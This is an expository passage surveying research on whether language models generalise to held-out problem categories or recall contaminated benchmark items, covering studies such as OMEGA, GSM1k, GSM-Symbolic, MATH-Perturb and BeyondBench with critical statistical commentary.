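| Training | Shift, rotate | APPLE → PPLEA → CCYRN |
| Test | Shift, shift | APPLE → PPLEA → PLEAP |

The model reproduced the whole chain correctly 100% of the time for combinations it had trained on and 0.01% of the time for the one left out. It scored zero when the test included an operation that was absent from training. That score is not very informative, because the model apparently receives only a symbol for the operation, with nothing to indicate what the symbol means.

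The 0.01% result is more informative. On the missing combination, the model always wrote the first step correctly but almost always gave the wrong answer, apparently because it continued with a pair of operations it had seen. A model trained only on rotate-then-shift made the opposite error when it had to do shift-then-rotate. Its answers were always right, but its steps were always wrong. The two orders give the same final string, so the model could write the steps of the familiar order and still reach CCYRN. Scoring only the final answers would have shown perfect transfer.

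Zhao and colleagues also changed the length and format of the problems. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to match the trained length. Models trained only on one-step problems failed on two-step problems, and vice versa. Inserting, deleting or replacing words in the query also lowered accuracy, mainly when the change affected the string or the operations.

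When the researchers fine-tuned a model with a small share of the excluded combination, about 1.5 examples in 10,000 were generally enough for it to start generalising quickly. If this holds elsewhere, a filter has to remove almost every example of a held-out category, since missing a few in every 10,000 could undo the exclusion.

The researchers explain their results with a bound on a model's average loss on the test problems:

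test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Δ measures how much the training and test problems differ, from 0 for the same distribution to 1 for no overlap. If training contains no problem of the test category, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, so it doesn't limit the results on a fully excluded category. Because it is an upper limit, it also can't show that a model must fail.

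### How far results from tiny models carry to large ones

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern at every size they trained, and similar trends when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the letter puzzles. This is evidence that adding parameters alone doesn't help. But all these models learned the puzzles from the same narrow data, and large models differ from small ones in the variety of their training data as well as in size.

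The COG networks may have succeeded where these models failed because their training was more varied. They practised 43 combinations of eight kinds of step. The letter models saw at most three pairs of operations, so they could learn the pairs without learning each operation separately. The length of training may also matter. In the word-endings experiments described earlier, OLMo-2 7B needed over a trillion more tokens to start combining the endings than to learn them one by one. A small model's short training on artificial data could end long before that point.

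The fine-tuning results are weaker support than they seem. Before fine-tuning, the 8B and 14B models gave random answers, although the 13-place rotation, a standard puzzle cipher, was surely in their pretraining data. They apparently didn't connect the researchers' notation with anything they had learned. Fine-tuning then taught them the notation using only a few combinations. The experiment doesn't test whether the models could shift a word twice when asked in English.

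Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that artificial strings lack the richness of natural language and that nobody can measure how far a test problem lies from a closed model's training data. Their experiments show that a model can write fluent reasoning steps and still fail as soon as a familiar combination changes. Experiments on pretrained models come closer to measuring how often a model trained on trillions of tokens does the same.

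### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained a pretrained model with reinforcement learning and kept certain kinds of problem out of that stage. They used a program to generate the problems from 40 templates across six areas of mathematics. This let them control exactly how the training and test problems differed, and they used three kinds of difference.

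| Kind of distance | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory (harder instances) | Count the rectangles whose sides lie on the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon | The same for a dodecagon, which has 12 sides |
| Compositional (combined skills) | Find the highest common factor of 21385 and 2961; find the real roots of a cubic | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
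| Transformative (a new strategy) | Count the distinct five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words that can be formed from n − 1 copies each of c, a and b |

In the compositional problem, a solver can factor the first polynomial into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second into (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the common divisor is x² + 1. The training set includes problems that require factoring and problems that require finding a common factor, but none that combine the two.

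The transformative problem looks like its training problem, but the same approach becomes unwieldy. In training, the model can go through the cases by the number of c's, which gives 130 words. In the test problem, the number of cases grows with n, so it is much easier to count all 3ⁿ strings of length n made from three letters and subtract the three that repeat a single letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

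For each setting, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems. In the exploratory runs, they trained on the two easiest levels of difficulty and tested on the third. On logic-grid puzzles, where the model started at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 points on new puzzles at the trained levels and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. In the blog post *OMEGA*, co-author Dziri (2025) gives average gains of 38 and 19 points.

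On some problems, the gains soon disappeared at higher levels. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level-3 common-factor problems from 6% to 10%. Training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy on level 5 at 3%, the same as without training.

Accuracy improved much less on problems that combine skills. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one skill, rotating polygons, by nearly 70 points from 13%, but accuracy on most combined problems rose by about 6 points or not at all. The polynomial example showed no gain. Sun and colleagues describe models that master both skills but fail to combine them, a description that fits some settings better than others. On pattern matching, for instance, training raised accuracy only from 6% to 22%, and a model that fails nearly four in five pattern-matching problems can't be expected to solve many that also require another skill. Two combinations gained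 more, 7.5 and 15 points, but the gains mostly shrank or vanished when the researchers replaced one or both skills with a neighbouring one.

On the transformative problems, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. It rose 10 points in one setting, but the model's written steps showed that it was still using the old method and had solved only variants simple enough for that method to work. In another setting, on the rank of a matrix, the model's accuracy on the test problems fell from 70% to 40% after training, while its accuracy on the type of problem it trained on rose 56 points. Practice on one method seems to have displaced a better one that the model already had.

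These experiments excluded categories only from reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5's pretraining data certainly included polynomials and probably counting by subtraction. The model's failures are evidence that reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems doesn't make a 7-billion-parameter model combine or replace methods. They are weaker evidence about what a model can do after much longer and more varied training.

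The researchers also tested four leading models of early 2025, without further training, on problems of rising difficulty, and accuracy fell from near the maximum to near zero. Arithmetic errors don't fully explain the drop. In wrong answers to matrix-rank problems, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, spent about 65% of its text on calculation at the easiest level and under 40% at the seventh, where guesses made up the difference. Its calculations were more often correct at the harder levels.

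### What reinforcement learning carries to new problems

OMEGA's matrix result suggests that reinforcement learning can change which method a model uses. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, examined this with a task that let them see the method. The model gets the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, together with an output, and has to find several inputs that produce it. For example, if the function doubles each digit and keeps only the last digit of each result, the output 46 has four possible inputs: 23, 28, 73 and 78. A solver can work backwards digit by digit, which Pang and Wang call derivation, or try whole strings until one fits, which they call enumeration.

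In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 functions and held out six. The model reached about 90% accuracy on the held-out functions when outputs had four to six digits and it had to give two answers. Leaving the functions out of training therefore did little harm by itself. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model had to give three to six answers, but it fell to 6% on functions that change the length of the string, which none of the training functions did.

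The model's method changed along with its score. It used derivation in 85% of its answers on the six held-out functions and in under half on the three harder tests. In most failures, it looped, trying strings until it ran out of space. A simple classifier could predict the method from the model's internal activity at the very start of its reasoning, before it had analysed the function.

Enumeration doesn't scale to harder problems. If one six-digit string out of a million is correct, a solver needs log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits of information to find it. Deriving one digit supplies log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so six steps are enough. Each wrong guess at the whole string rules out only one of the million candidates. With ten digits, derivation takes ten steps, while enumeration may take up to ten billion guesses.

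Pang and Wang then mixed in an equal number of problems whose functions have exactly one input for each output. These problems are less like the test, which asks for several answers, but guessing rarely works on them. On the harder tests, the model derived its answers nearly twice as often and its accuracy rose substantially, while results on the held-out functions did not noticeably change. When one-answer problems made up three quarters of the mix, the model derived answers even more often but was less accurate than with the even mix, because it had less practice at finding several answers and made more calculation mistakes. Two models with the same score on held-out functions can therefore differ greatly on problems slightly further from the training data.

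Transfer to real mathematics was small. Averaged over six benchmarks, the untrained model scored 35.1%, the model trained only on many-answer problems 35.9% and the model with mixed training 39.8%. Most of the mixed-training model's gain comes from three small competition sets, two of them with only 30 questions each. On the 500-problem MATH sample, the three models scored 76.0%, 77.2% and 75.8%, in the same order.

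In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether it matters if reinforcement learning leaves out the test questions. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then compared the two on the test. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepScaler is a collection of maths problems, and HeadQA is a set of healthcare exam questions.

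| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

The two kinds of training gave nearly the same score. Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are too repetitive for unseen test questions to show whether a model generalises.

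Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning taught the model very little about individual questions. The copy that trained on the MATH test still got about a quarter of it wrong, so it hadn't memorised the answers. Practice on one set of healthcare questions can't have taught many of the facts needed for another, so the 23-point rise on HeadQA probably came from better use of what the model already knew. If so, test questions that leak into a short reinforcement-learning run may inflate scores less than the same questions in fine-tuning data.

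Their next experiment comes closer to leaving out a category. They pooled 44,785 problems from the four benchmarks, clustered them by meaning, and trained a model on 2,000 problems from the middle of one cluster. They then tested it on five groups of 80 problems at increasing distances from that centre. For the 7B model, the gain over the untrained model fell steadily from 7.25 points in the closest group to −2.5 in the farthest. For the 3B model, it fell from 2.25 to −3.75. A loss of 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80, so the claim that training hurt performance on distant problems is weakly supported. The steady decline in both models is better supported, and it suggests that training on one kind of problem mostly helps with related kinds.

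In a last test, Chen and colleagues rewrote maths problems with a false rule, such as doing addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 becomes 20. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2%, and in one example it didn't apply the new rule. They reported no score for the model before reinforcement learning, so that training may not have caused the weakness. Three human reviewers also found that about 5% of a sample of problems couldn't be solved under the stated rule.

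### Memorising puzzles and learning to solve them

When the category does get into training, a model can memorise the problems and also learn to solve others like them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured both in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". Ann must be the knight. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knight", Ben must be the knight. A model that repeats its memorised answer to the first puzzle will get the second wrong.

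Their memorisation score is

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change of this kind. For example, if a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 40 of those 90 once they change, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5. In other words, the model solves half of all the puzzles in their original form only.

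Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles for each number of characters from two to eight. The memorization score reached about 50% on training puzzles with eight characters. It was higher for harder puzzles and generally lower for GPT-4o-mini. Changes in wording affected the models less than changes in logic, except when knights lied and knaves told the truth. In that test, accuracy was close to zero, and Llama 3 8B's memorization score was about 80%. The researchers treat this test as a reference only, since the swapped roles conflict with the ordinary meanings of "knight" and "knave".

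A high score isn't always a sign of memorisation. A model that solves every puzzle with probability p, independently each time, has an expected score of p(1 − p), which can reach 0.25 without any memorisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored just above 0.3 on freshly generated three-person puzzles that it had presumably never seen, so inconsistency probably accounts for most of that score. The 50% score on the training puzzles is well above what inconsistency could produce.

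Accuracy on new puzzles kept rising while the models memorised the training puzzles. This happened even when fine-tuning used only questions and answers, with no written steps, and what the models learned carried over between puzzles with different numbers of characters. So a model can memorise particular items and still learn the method. Removing the test items but leaving the rest of their category in the training data therefore preserves most of the advantage.

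### Near-copies in an open training corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for that advantage in real training data. They searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text, made up of a 1% sample of its pretraining data and all of its later training data. For each test problem, they retrieved the texts closest in meaning, and a language model judged whether each one was a semantic duplicate. One problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and they found another program that does the same thing in a different way.

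Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the test problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The MBPP figure is reliable because about 40% of the closest matches were true duplicates. The Codeforces figure depends more on the judge's accuracy. In a hand-checked sample, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates, and even a 1% rate would give a problem with 100 unrelated matches a 63% chance of at least one false duplicate. The researchers ran a second check with a stronger model to remove such errors. The Codeforces figure could also be too low, because the judge missed 30% of one type of true duplicate and the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data.

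To test the effect of duplicates in training data, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on copies or rewritten versions of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. They paired MuSR, which consists of long stories that require several steps of deduction, with TrueDetective, which consists of detective puzzles. They also paired HumanEval with MBPP, since both ask the model to write short Python programs.

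| Fine-tuning data | Before | Half it trained on | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | TrueDetective, 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | TrueDetective, 28.3% → 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | ARC-Challenge, 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | ARC-Challenge, 50.1% → 49.3% |
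| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | HumanEval, 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | HumanEval, 55.3% → 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 22 points whether or not the model had trained on a version of the test item. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning a gain that extends to new items in the same benchmark but not to other benchmarks. The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that benchmark.

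The first half of the claim is well supported for MuSR, but the evidence that gains don't extend beyond the benchmark is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. HumanEval is the only partner benchmark that closely resembles the one it is paired with, and accuracy on it rose by almost 12 points with semantic duplicates. The researchers describe the partner benchmarks as imperfect.

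Fine-tuning on many duplicates could exaggerate the effect, so the researchers also mixed duplicates into ordinary training data at a rate of 4 per 10,000 examples for each MuSR item, which they estimated from MBPP. In Olmo 3 and two Qwen models, accuracy on items with no duplicates was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates. The rate is realistic for each item, but duplicates of all 125 items together made up 5% of the data. In Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the accuracy of the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

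Splitting a benchmark into training and test items doesn't create an unfamiliar test, because on MuSR the unfamiliar half gained as much as the familiar one. A held-out category also has to be defined more by method than by topic. When the researchers fine-tuned on the non-duplicate training texts closest in meaning to MuSR items, accuracy moved only from 66.0% to between 65.3% and 68.6%. Removing everything on the same topic could therefore delete a lot of harmless text and still leave in a problem about something else that needs the same steps. Subject labels like those in MATH are at best a rough guide to which texts to remove.

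MuSR is close to a naturally held-out category. The researchers found nothing like it in Olmo 3's later training data or in a 1% sample of its pretraining data, and the model scored 66.0% before any extra practice. Some of that score comes from guessing, since the questions are multiple choice, and the rest of the pretraining data could contain similar stories.

### Measuring the effect of exposure on the same problem

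Most of these comparisons use different problems for the exposed and unexposed sets, and the unexposed ones may be harder. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this by testing each problem both with and without exposure. It contains 2,048 generated small programming tasks, each with one missing value. For example, a task might ask for all records with a value of at least some number, with 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the choices. The correct choice depends on a private list that matches a code printed in the task to the answer, and a model can't work out this list from the task.

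Singh then trained two adapters for each model and programming language. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a tester can attach to a finished model. Adapter A trained on the private answers for half of the tasks and adapter B on the answers for the other half, each task appearing 64 times in two formats. Every task therefore has one adapter that saw its answer and one that didn't, and the effect of exposure is the average over tasks of

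accuracy with the exposed adapter − accuracy with the unexposed adapter.

The difficulty of a task cancels out because the same task appears on both sides of the comparison. The general effect of extra training also cancels out, because both adapters had the same amount.

| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain, same wording | Gain, reworded | Gain, renamed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
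| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 | +3.2 | +3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 | +10.3 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 | +4.1 | +4.5 |

Exposure raised accuracy in all four cases, and every 95% interval for the gain excludes zero. Without exposure, the models scored 25%, the same as guessing. This confirms that the tasks can't be solved by reasoning, so the gains come entirely from recall.

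It is not very surprising that the gains survived rewording and renaming, because the code that identifies the answer stayed the same in every version and a model could look it up whatever the surrounding text. The size of the gains is specific to this setup. Singh attached the adapters at less than half strength and trained only one per case, so a different strength or a second training run could give quite different numbers. Singh notes that the results don't estimate the effect of ordinary web contamination, where an answer appears a few times among trillions of words.

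The exchange between two adapters could also be useful for whole categories. A tester could train one copy of a model on number theory but not geometry and a second copy on geometry but not number theory, then test both on both subjects. If number theory is harder, it will be harder for both copies, so the difference between their scores on a subject will isolate what training on that subject added.

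## Tests that alter known problems or generate fresh ones

Karmakar, Prenner and colleagues (2022), in *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, gave 115 Python exercises from a programming site to Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code. Codex solved 111 of them without any examples in the prompt. The researchers then changed the goal of 20 exercises, and Codex failed 17 of these, often by returning a solution to the original. When they changed one exercise to ask for the product of the numbers in a set instead of the sum, Codex wrote the same program as before, which adds the numbers. Difficulty can't explain that failure, because a product is no harder to program than a sum.

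They also gave Codex only the first sentence of 88 exercises in which that sentence doesn't state the goal, and for 33 it still wrote a solution that passed the site's tests. One prompt said only that a Dr. John Wesley has a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote a program that computes the average mark, as the rest of the exercise asks. When they removed only the description of the input and output formats, Codex solved 84 of 100 exercises. This second result is weaker evidence of recall, because exercises on one site probably share conventions that a model can learn without memorising any single exercise.

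### Three ways to change a problem

A tester can change a problem's numbers, its wording, or the method it needs. The table shows each change applied to the question "What is the last digit of 7⁵⁰?", whose answer is 9.

| Change | New question | Answer | What a drop in accuracy can indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | What is the last digit of 7⁸³? | 3 | The model had recalled the old answer, or the new numbers are harder to work with |
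| Wording | Seven people each write to 7 new people, who each write to 7 more, and so on. What is the last digit of the number of people in the 50th group, if the first has 7? | 9 | The model had relied on the familiar text, or the new text is longer or unclear |
| Method | What is the first digit of 7⁵⁰? | 1 | The model applied the old method where it no longer works, or it doesn't know the new one |

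The last question differs from the original by one word, but the cycle of last digits doesn't help answer it. A solver can use logarithms instead: log₁₀ 7 ≈ 0.845, so 7⁵⁰ ≈ 10^42.25 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁴².

Accuracy alone can't separate the two explanations in each row, but the wrong answers can help. For 7⁸³, an answer of 9 suggests recall, as in the earlier example of 7⁵¹, while an answer of 7 may come from miscounting the cycle. The comparison is fair only if both versions are equally hard for a solver who has seen neither, and most disputes about the following tests are over whether this is true.

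### New versions of school problems

GSM8K was an obvious candidate for such tests, because by 2024 the best models solved over 95% of it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without any help from language models. They matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K's. Reviewers who were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 of the new ones.

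Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k's new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on them at almost every model size. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved over half of GSM1k, so it had learned to solve such problems, though it had probably memorised some too.

Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But two versions of one Mistral model had similar drops, although one assigned the text the lowest probability of any model and the other the highest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on data similar to GSM8K, or used GSM8K scores to choose which version to release. Either would raise a model's GSM8K score without a leak of the test questions.

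In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models with eight worked examples in the prompt. On the original questions, 21 of the models scored above the middle of their range on the new sets. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. From these and other results, they hypothesised that current models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

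They also treated the spread between sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. But chance alone produces a spread like this. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart. Real questions vary in difficulty, which narrows the spread somewhat. Within weeks of the paper's release, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) called for more rigorous analysis of such results in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations*.

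In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only 8 models performed significantly differently on the original and new questions. For 5 of those, the difference was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, such as asking for a short program instead of a written solution.

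They also found that the new questions contain larger numbers. The share of numbers below a given size differs between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points. To measure the effect, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question (44 and 58 give 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.4) and included this total in the analysis. The drop was then no longer significant in half of the remaining cases.

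In their revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that they chose number ranges close to GSM8K's and that models still calculate accurately within the expanded ranges. Długosz and colleagues' count contradicts the first point. Even if the second is true, it doesn't settle the matter, because a model can multiply two numbers correctly as a separate problem but make a mistake when the same multiplication is one of six steps.

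The critics' result is also limited, because with only 100 original questions, a modest drop can be real and still miss statistical significance. Some effect is likely, since 21 of 25 models differed in the same direction. But all of them were tested on the same 100 originals, and if those happened to have easy numbers, every model would have scored higher on them. The evidence fits a small loss in some older, smaller models, but it doesn't support a general claim that language models can't reason.

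Accuracy in the GSM-Symbolic study fell most, by up to 65%, when the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. For several models, accuracy stayed low even when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause.

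*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes a rerun with GPT-4o and two newer Claude models. The original result reappeared only when the test included questions in which the added clause might reasonably affect the answer, and the effect was much smaller without them. The kiwi question is clear because a small kiwi is still a kiwi, but a clause about a discount or a broken item could well change a total. The outcome depends on which questions the auditor calls ambiguous, so an auditor should decide this before seeing the models' answers.

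### New versions of competition problems

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) turns 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into small programs that produce a new question and its answer each time they run. In one original, the solver must find the probability that the two E's are not next to each other after the letters of SIXTEEN are shuffled. The answer is 5/7. For any word of n letters with exactly two E's, it is (n − 2)/n, so a 12-letter word gives 10/12 = 5/6. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

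"Functional Benchmarks and the Reasoning Gap" defines a model's functional accuracy as the share of problems it solves both in the original form and in all three new versions. The reasoning gap is the percentage by which functional accuracy falls below ordinary accuracy. It ranged from 58% to 80% across the models tested.

These large gaps could come from inconsistency as well as memorisation, just as inconsistency could inflate the memorisation score for knights-and-knaves puzzles. A model with an independent 0.7 chance of solving each version solves all four with probability 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, so its reasoning gap is (0.70 − 0.24)/0.70 ≈ 66%. Real models solve some problems every time, which would make the gap from inconsistency smaller, so part of the reported gap may still come from recall. The researchers expected better prompts to shrink the gaps, since they hadn't asked the models for a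 chain of thought.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) changes the method a problem requires as well as its numbers. Twelve doctoral students took 279 of MATH's hardest problems and wrote two variants of each. The simple variant changes the problem slightly and needs the same method. The hard variant also changes as little text as possible, but the original method no longer works.

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
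|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Most models scored only slightly lower on the simple variants than on the originals, and GPT-4o's 5-point drop amounts to 14 problems. MetaMath, the exception, solved 32.3% of the originals from MATH's training set but only 5.2% of those from the test set. On the simple variants, it scored between 7% and 8% for both sets. This is the pattern expected from a model that memorised the training problems, and it would not be visible in the test-set scores alone.

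Huang and colleagues did not find the huge gaps seen on functional MATH, and they take this as a sign that newer models have improved. Some of the difference must come from the scoring, though, because functional accuracy requires four correct answers in a row, while the simple variants require only one.

The drops on the hard variants are harder to interpret because the students wrote these problems to need more advanced mathematics, so even a model that had never seen the originals would do worse on them. To estimate how much memorised methods contribute, the researchers read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed 8 of o1-mini's 20 errors and 5 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 20 to memorisation.

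In one case, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a talk. The original problem asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 10/120 = 1/12. The hard variant asks for the probability that the first speaker sits next to the second and the second next to the third. This also requires the second speaker to sit in the middle, which happens in a third of the consecutive arrangements, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. In 20 repeated attempts, it got the problem right half the time. Putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt could also lower accuracy on the hard variants, as some of the misleading examples did earlier.

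Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried the first two kinds of change on much harder problems. They collected 1,051 from the 1938 to 2024 editions of the Putnam, a US university mathematics contest. Four variants of each problem only rename the variables. A fifth changes the constants but keeps the steps of the solution. OpenAI's o3 solved 51.5% of the originals. Its score fell 4.7 percentage points when random strings replaced the variable names and 12.9 points when the constants changed, but rose 1.3 points with long descriptive names. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 18 models tested, fell from about 78% to 73% with random strings and to 63.5% with new constants.

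Results from renaming variables are easier to interpret than results from changing constants, because renaming leaves the mathematics unchanged, while new constants can make the same steps harder to carry out. However, a 16-character string is also harder to keep track of than x. Hao and colleagues had o3 generate the variants and check them repeatedly, and people spot-checked a tenth of them. These checks can catch wrong answers, but only a comparison with human solvers, like the one Zhang and colleagues ran, would show whether the new problems are as hard as the originals.

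### Changing the answer options

Most of these tests need problems with numbers or variables, but the change in *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) works for any multiple-choice question. It replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which is then the right choice. If the options for the last digit of 7⁵⁰ were 1, 3, 7 and 9, a model that remembers the answer as 9 would no longer find it among the options.

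On MMLU, the models' accuracy fell by 57% on average. OpenAI's o3-mini went from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%. GPT-3.5's score is far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it must have avoided the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining that "none of the others" is rarely correct.

The 57% drop on MMLU is a poor measure of memorised answers, because accuracy also fell by 50% on university-entrance questions that had never been public. The models could hardly have memorised those questions, so most of the loss on MMLU probably has another cause. The altered questions also set a different task, since a model that half-knows a fact can often pick it out of four options but must know it well to reject three wrong ones. The seven-point gap between the two drops is a better hint of contamination,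 although the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

### Getting every version right

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) updated this record with 18 recent models. Its 544 questions are tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. They come in 136 families of four, each with a new question and three variants that change names, layout or the order of clauses. The researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong.

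The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right on four tries at each of the four questions in a family. The researchers computed this from six tries per question. If a model got c of the six right, the chance that four tries drawn from them are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For five right answers out of six, this is 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so a single wrong answer in 24 tries reduces it from 1 to one third. The drop from about 97% to 86% therefore reflects rare mistakes and a demanding score.

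Few of the wrong answers look like recall. A second model sorted them by cause and attributed 73% to misreading an image and 8% to answering a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with a changed condition. This mistake, which Codex also made, occurred in under 1% of all tries. The rate is weak evidence about altered famous problems in general, since most of the questions weren't versions of one.

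Failures also rarely affected a whole family. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had only one failed question out of four. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and almost none failed the other three. Because those models came from different companies, that variant is probably harder than the others, even though it passed the researchers' check for consistent logic. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but Kelly and colleagues didn't test them on the variants or on repeated tries.

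### How a generator keeps its problems fresh

Templates can make new versions of existing problems, but a program can also generate problems without an original. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, wrote generators for 44 kinds of task, from adding lists of numbers to Sudoku, with 117 variations. A solver program checks the problems and finds every valid answer. They estimate the risk that at least one test problem appears in the training data as

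1 − exp(−nN/M).

Here n is the number of test problems, N is the number of items in the training data, and M is the number of problems the generator could produce. A given test problem matches a given training item with probability 1/M. There are nN such pairs, so the expected number of matches is nN/M, and the chance of no match is about exp(−nN/M).

The researchers put M above 10¹⁵ for every task and assume that N is below 10¹². For a single test problem, nN/M is then at most 0.001, which is why they call contamination negligible. But they tested open models on 1,000 problems per variation, which raises the limit on nN/M to 1 and the chance of at least one match to as much as 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. For the 100 problems per task that they gave commercial models, the chance is up to about 10%. The effect on scores is still small, because one match in 1,000 problems can raise a score by only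 0.1 points.

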